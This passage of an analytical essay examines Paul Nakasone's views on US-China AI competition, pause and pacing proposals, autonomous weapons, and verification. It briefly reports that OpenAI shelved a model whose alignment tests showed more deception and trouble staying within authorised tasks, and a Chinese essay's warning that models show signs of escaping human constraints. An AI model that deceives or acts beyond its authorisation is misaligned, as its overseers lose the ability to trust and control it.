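This is some of the best evidence that his views reflect more than OpenAI's commercial interests, since OpenAI stood to gain if its rival lost government business. It is not conclusive, as every AI company, including OpenAI, has reason to fear a government that can blacklist one of them over a contract dispute. His argument was also sound on its own terms, because excluding one of the strongest American developers makes little sense if the United States is in a contest with China. The NSA seems to have agreed,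 at least in practice. In June, Small Wars Journal carried the headline of a Financial Times report that the agency had embedded Anthropic engineers for AI cyber operations.

Nakasone was less persuasive on surveillance, one of the main fears about using frontier models in classified systems. He said that any surveillance must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, and that the public needed to trust the agencies to follow the law. Critics worry that these rules are too weak. They were written on the assumption that analysts could read only a small part of what an agency collects, but a language model can read nearly all of it. Nakasone accepted that lawmakers need to think about how to monitor military AI but did not propose a method.

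### What allies are for

Nakasone regards allies as an advantage that China cannot match. At CSIS he called the American network of partners "truly a competitive advantage" because it lets the United States see what adversaries are doing all over the world. His usual example is the hunt-forward missions. American teams first went to Ukraine in 2018 and kept returning, and he said this preparation was one reason the United States could share intelligence with Ukraine so effectively once the war began. The Americans had to know that the Ukrainians could protect what they received. He also praised the decision to publish secret intelligence about Russia's invasion plans, which he said built a coalition, disrupted the Russians and helped Ukraine.

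He has been blunter with allies about AI. "Like it or not, you're going to be working with American companies," he told the Munich audience, and said he was very concerned about the idea of decoupling technology and information sharing. Dag Baehr, vice president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed that Americans own most of the technology and that Europeans had to accept it. Many European officials want more control over the systems they depend on, and the Anthropic affair a few weeks later gave them a new reason. If Washington could suddenly cut off an American company, a foreign customer might wonder how secure its own access was.

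The administration has also weakened some of the offices that such cooperation needs. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reports that the State Department has broken up its cyber diplomacy bureau and fired nearly a dozen of its staff. The new national strategy calls for allies to carry more of the burden but doesn't explain what that means in cyberspace.

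Nakasone's examples of working with allies come almost entirely from cyber defence, but allies may matter more to AI through their role in making chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced processors, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Export controls work much better when the Taiwanese and Dutch governments take part. An American semiconductor strategy is therefore partly a strategy for working with allies, a connection Nakasone has not developed in public.

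### DeepSeek and the spread of Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Its performance, close to that of the best American models, surprised many people in Washington. Nakasone joked that it was surely "by chance" that R1 had appeared two days after Altman and others announced Stargate, a vast American data-centre project, at the White House. The announcement actually came on 21 January, the day after R1's release.

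Nakasone's main worry about DeepSeek was where users' data goes, which he compared to the earlier public debate about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Congress had voted to ban unless its owner sold it. When the interviewer said that DeepSeek also lacked safeguards and might explain how to make a bomb, Nakasone said this concerned him too, but immediately returned to the subject of data.

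The TikTok comparison fits DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to servers in China, but not R1's weights, which DeepSeek also gave away. An American company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. Safeguards are a bigger problem with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

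Many American companies have since adopted such models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which two Republican committee chairmen name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

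That last proposal is a better answer than Nakasone's warning about data because it addresses the reason companies make this choice. Telling a business that its data might go to China will not persuade it to drop a model it runs itself, but offering a good American model at the same price might.

### What it means to lead

Nakasone has never given a measure of American leadership, and the available measures produce different results. A gap in months is usually the time since the leading model reached the follower's current score. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models sold to the public. He put the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo,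 about six months behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured only cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The gap it found is about twice as long as Raschka's and closer to what Nakasone worries about. Neither figure compares the two countries' best models directly, because both leave out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Mythos when the company was withholding it in April. Distillation may also bring a Chinese model closer to American models on tests than on unfamiliar work.

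In early 2025 a representative of OpenAI told Brunswick Social Value Review (2025) that the United States was between six months and three years ahead. That was only an impression, so it can't be used to calculate how much the lead has shrunk. The late-2026 figures still show an American lead, but of six months or less.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, questions whether frontier models are the right measure of the competition. He sees China competing in several races at once, above all the race to use AI across its economy. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a Brookings podcast on which he was a guest, discussed whether "race" is a useful word when the two countries have different goals and strategies. A country with the second-best model could benefit more than the leader if its factories, hospitals and government offices used AI sooner.

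Mark Esposito and Bruno Sergi argue in Japan Herald's *AI as Statecraft* that counts of chips, investment and patents are "proxies, not explanations", and that the contest depends on getting organisations to adopt AI. Their argument directly challenges a strategy built on four inputs. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also expect national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the military, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts think.

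If this view is right, inputs such as chips and electricity still matter, since a hospital that uses AI all day needs them too, but the priorities change. An American company that runs a cheap Chinese model would be partly a success for the United States because it is putting AI to work, even though an American developer has lost a customer.

A frontier lead is most likely to be decisive in hacking, where the first country with a better model can find flaws that nobody else knows about. Even there, a lead of six or seven months helps only if defenders act in that time, and Nakasone's own account suggests many will not. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone*, reports that Nakasone told a security conference in May that the United States had known about Volt Typhoon for more than three years and still had not removed most of it from critical infrastructure. At the same event,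 he said of new forms of encryption, "Innovation is one thing, but you have to integrate it," which is close to Chan's position.

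## Whether competition with China rules out slowing down

A country with a lead of a few months could easily lose it by pausing development. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and some researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Mike Rounds, the top Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, objected the same day that a pause could raise national security concerns, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major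 halt to AI systems*.

Nakasone testified to a House subcommittee the next morning. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, said that the United States had paused some of its work in space in the 1990s while its adversaries continued theirs, and asked whether they would do the same if American companies now paused AI. Nakasone replied that adversaries would "continue to look to exploit" it. Gaetz then asked whether a pause might hold back American capabilities. Nakasone said that he hadn't thought about that and that it was a matter of policy. When Gaetz asked again, Nakasone talked about developing talent and techniques.

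A minute later, Gaetz asked a different question, which was who was ahead in AI. Nakasone said that the United States was, judging from "discussions with experts", but that this was "a tenuous place" and the country had to keep investing. Another congressman, Morgan Luttrell, suspected that China was ahead because it was spending so much. Nakasone answered that spending money doesn't make a country the best, and that America's advantage lay in getting the right information to its forces. He offered to say more in closed session, but in public he gave almost no evidence about AI models themselves.

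The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Nakasone had warned about the negative effects of a pause and said that the American advantage would weaken if companies stopped. Neither statement appears in the official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2024). He clearly doubted that adversaries would stop, but he declined to judge the pause. Nobody asked him about the signatories' proposal, which was for a verified pause that included all the main developers.

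### The "second place" argument

By the autumn of 2024, when he was on OpenAI's board, Nakasone had made the points of a fuller argument, most of them in The Record's *Nakasone on exploding pagers, life after the NSA* and the rest in his 2023 testimony. He said that the American lead is small and that adversaries will not stop if America does. If one of them takes the lead, he argued, it will use AI to monitor Americans and develop cyber weapons. He believed the United States can deal with the problems AI brings, such as lost jobs and autonomous weapons, "as long as we're the leader". Together, these points would imply that America should not slow down on its own. Nakasone has not combined them this way himself, and in 2024 he spoke of "our adversaries" rather than China.

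China already does much of what Nakasone warns about, even though it trails the United States in AI, as the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon intrusions show. Losing the US lead would matter because better AI would make such campaigns larger and harder to detect, but having that lead has not protected Americans from them.

The claim that the leading country can solve AI's other problems is harder to defend. What happens to people who lose their jobs depends on taxes, benefits and retraining, which a government can change whether its companies are first or second. The leading country may also lose jobs sooner. A lead does provide time. A company three months ahead can spend some of those months testing a model and fixing the faults it finds, and still be in front. If it never uses the time this way, the lead does little for safety. Nakasone's argument needs a rule for when to use up part of the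 lead, and he hasn't offered one.

His remarks to The Record in March 2025 make the omission more noticeable. He said that AI's speed had surprised him most. ChatGPT had begun in 2022 as a "very mediocre high school student", and by 2025 models could reason and carry out research, perhaps sooner than he had expected when he left government. He was satisfied with OpenAI's safety testing, but said that people were only beginning to think about what AI would do to medicine, education and jobs. He also said "the jury's out" on whether AI would be a tool for hackers, though he had been convinced that it would when he left the NSA a year earlier.

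People who want to slow AI down start from much the same observations. They also worry that developers could lose control of an AI system, a concern Nakasone did not raise in either interview. A lead over China would not protect against that, because the system could be American.

### Human control of weapons

Nakasone's own account of autonomous weapons counts against the claim that the country leading in AI can manage its dangers. He gave the example of a drone in Ukraine, where jamming can cut it off from its operator or confuse its navigation. A drone that could steer and recognise a target by itself would not need the connection. "They have no problems with the absence of a human in the loop," he said of America's adversaries, meaning that no person would have to approve the decision to attack.

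According to Nakasone, the Pentagon's policies always keep a human in the loop for critical and lethal targeting. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023 while he was in command, is less strict. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike. Nakasone drew the line according to what was at stake. He asked whether a machine could decide on a lethal attack and answered "Perhaps not", but he left open whether it should need permission to look for a flaw in a network and patch it.

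He also expected adversaries to push the United States into decisions of this kind. If he is right, leading in AI would not remove that pressure, because a drone that must wait for approval is at a disadvantage against one that need not, even if the first drone's owner has the better frontier model. Pressure also comes from inside the American government. The Cipher Brief reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. By May some senior officers were urging caution, including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

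Nakasone named no adversary that had taken humans out of lethal decisions, and China has accepted at least one limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check that the other is keeping the promise, but they made it while competing hard in AI, and neither fell behind as a result.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

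Three years after the pause letter, AI companies and their employees revived the idea of slowing down. Most now call it pacing, meaning slowing development in agreed, checkable steps without a general halt. They worry mainly that models will soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that progress will then be too fast for the people who check it. Cilluffo's *Closing the frontier AI gap* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had proposed a global agreement on how to slow development. The company warned that AI able to build itself "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

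On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Sam Altman and other AI leaders supported pacing. The objection that China would not stop if America did does not apply to most of the employees' proposal, because they were asking for the means to slow down together.

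In September OpenAI's chief scientist argued for a slowdown in AI research (Deutscher, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). A week later Altman called for pacing again and said AI development was "walking a narrow middle path", while President Trump insisted that he was not downplaying the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories, and that would let the government block risky training. After developing a model much stronger than its previous one, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

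Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is partly fair, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. But the waiting period would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, which in November was Anthropic. The charge also doesn't settle whether the United States could safely wait.

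The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more sympathetic but still cautious. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it much less certain how far this would speed AI up or how dangerous it would be. It supports some preparation now, partly because frightened lawmakers might otherwise pass something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centres. But it calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and says that slowing down would have real drawbacks.

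In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Nakasone sits on the committee that reviews OpenAI's releases, but there is no public evidence that he took part in the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Delaying a release sets a company back less than stopping research would, and other American companies kept working in the meantime, so the episode is weak evidence of how far a national slowdown would set the US back.

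Nakasone appears to have made no public statement on any of the 2026 proposals. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) reports that he spoke about the NSA's reorganisation and AI in hacking at a security conference on 6 October, three weeks after Altman's call. He said that in 2018 intruders took hours to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the network, and that by 2025 the average was 29 minutes. But he thought there was "a defender's window right now", because adversaries had not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure. If he is right, a slowdown that China ignored would help it close the window sooner, whereas one that China joined would give American utilities longer to repair their systems.

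### What a halt would do to a three-month lead

Suppose the United States leads China by three months, roughly the gap between the best public American models and the best Chinese open-weight one, and both countries keep their present speeds except when they pause. If only American companies paused for six months, Chinese companies would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end. A 90-day American pause would use up the lead, and a 60-day pause would leave one month of it. If both countries paused for the same six months, the United States would still lead by three months when they resumed.

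The result changes if Chinese developers depend partly on American models, for example through distillation. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *T* the length of an American halt in months, and *d* the share of Chinese speed that comes from copying American models. If the halt stops that copying immediately, the lead afterwards is *L* − (1 − *d*)*T*. With a three-month lead and *d* at one half, a six-month halt eliminates the lead, and a 90-day wait reduces it to a month and a half.

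But a halt in training would not immediately cut off the help Chinese companies get from American models, because the existing models would still be on sale. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that adversaries don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems when they can copy what they want from the publicly released models those systems are built on. Chinese companies could therefore continue at full speed until they caught up, and would slow down only once they had nothing better to copy.

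| | Chinese speed unchanged | Half speed from the first day | Half speed after drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| America alone stops for six months | 3 months behind | level | 1.5 months behind |
| America alone waits 90 days | level | 1.5 months ahead | level |
| Both stop for six months | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

One half is only an illustration, since the true share is unknown. If most of China's progress is its own, the first column is the most accurate. Dependence on American models would limit how far ahead China could get, but it would preserve the American lead only if American companies could also keep Chinese users from using them.

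Amodei's 90-day wait is milder than the complete halt assumed in the example. A company could keep testing its new model, selling its older ones and doing research without the new model's help, so it would lose less than 90 days. But the wait would recur. Two strong models in a year, each delayed by a full 60 days, would add up to four months of delay.

The effect of a joint halt also depends on its design. The 2023 letter set GPT-4 as the ceiling, so a Chinese company below that level could have kept training without breaking the terms and caught up while the leader waited. To preserve a lead, each country would have to stop where it was, and China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place.

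The assumption of steady speeds may also be wrong. If better models make research much faster, a country that waits falls behind by more than the time it spent waiting. But a lead in models may be worth less than it appears. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief said that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. If so, the United States gives up less by waiting.

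### Whether China would slow down

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for about two decades, rejects the idea that China would keep racing if America slowed. He called it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, and complained that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had just repeated it. In his view, only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's aim of building AI that matches humans in every area and then improves itself. Like Chan, he thinks the Chinese government cares more about using AI throughout industry.

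Graylin's best evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, when Washington offered to let China buy them. He argues that a government racing to build the most powerful AI would have accepted, but China preferred to keep customers for its own chipmakers. This suggests that Beijing will accept a delay of some months in return for independence. But a country that accepts a delay to make its own chips is investing in going faster later, which is different from agreeing to slow down.

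Graylin also points to regulation. China's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and he says that Chinese laboratories are liable for harm their models cause. These rules show that China regulates AI, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a slowdown, partly because the checks cover political messaging as well as safety. Graylin says that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". He means to reassure Americans that they can regulate AI without losing much speed, but his remark also supports doubts that China would slow down.

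Chinese opinion is more divided about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that apply throughout an AI system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

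In early December, Chinese researchers opposed Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slowdown and said they preferred targeted safeguards. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) quoted the view that "development is paramount". An essay in a Party journal shows that officials may discuss the worst risks openly, which makes negotiation easier to imagine but does not commit the government to anything. On this evidence, Nakasone was probably right in 2023 that China would not copy an American pause, but nobody has made a serious offer to test whether it would accept limits that bound both countries.

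The two governments have at least begun to talk, with Trump and Xi discussing safety guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026. Graylin thinks both sides want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. He proposes hotlines so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for one by the other, and he wants each to warn the other about security flaws in its banks and power grid. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called in November for a permanent dialogue. He said the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans did, according to *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026).

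Nakasone's evidence about Volt Typhoon makes parts of this hard to accept. American officials will be reluctant to list the weaknesses of the power grid for a government whose hackers are hiding in it. A hotline needs much less trust, and an agreement to slow down might too, if each side could check the other's compliance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a class of missiles, and American inspectors then kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory.

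AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and counting their chips would give a rough limit on how much training a country could do. But Graylin says most recent gains have come from better methods rather than more computing, and an inspector cannot see a better method from outside the building. He also describes a large Chinese model trained on 50,000 Huawei chips, which American export records would not reveal. Much of the checking would fall to intelligence agencies, above all the NSA. Nakasone is a former director of the NSA and unusually well placed to judge whether it could catch China cheating, but he does not seem to have addressed the question in public.
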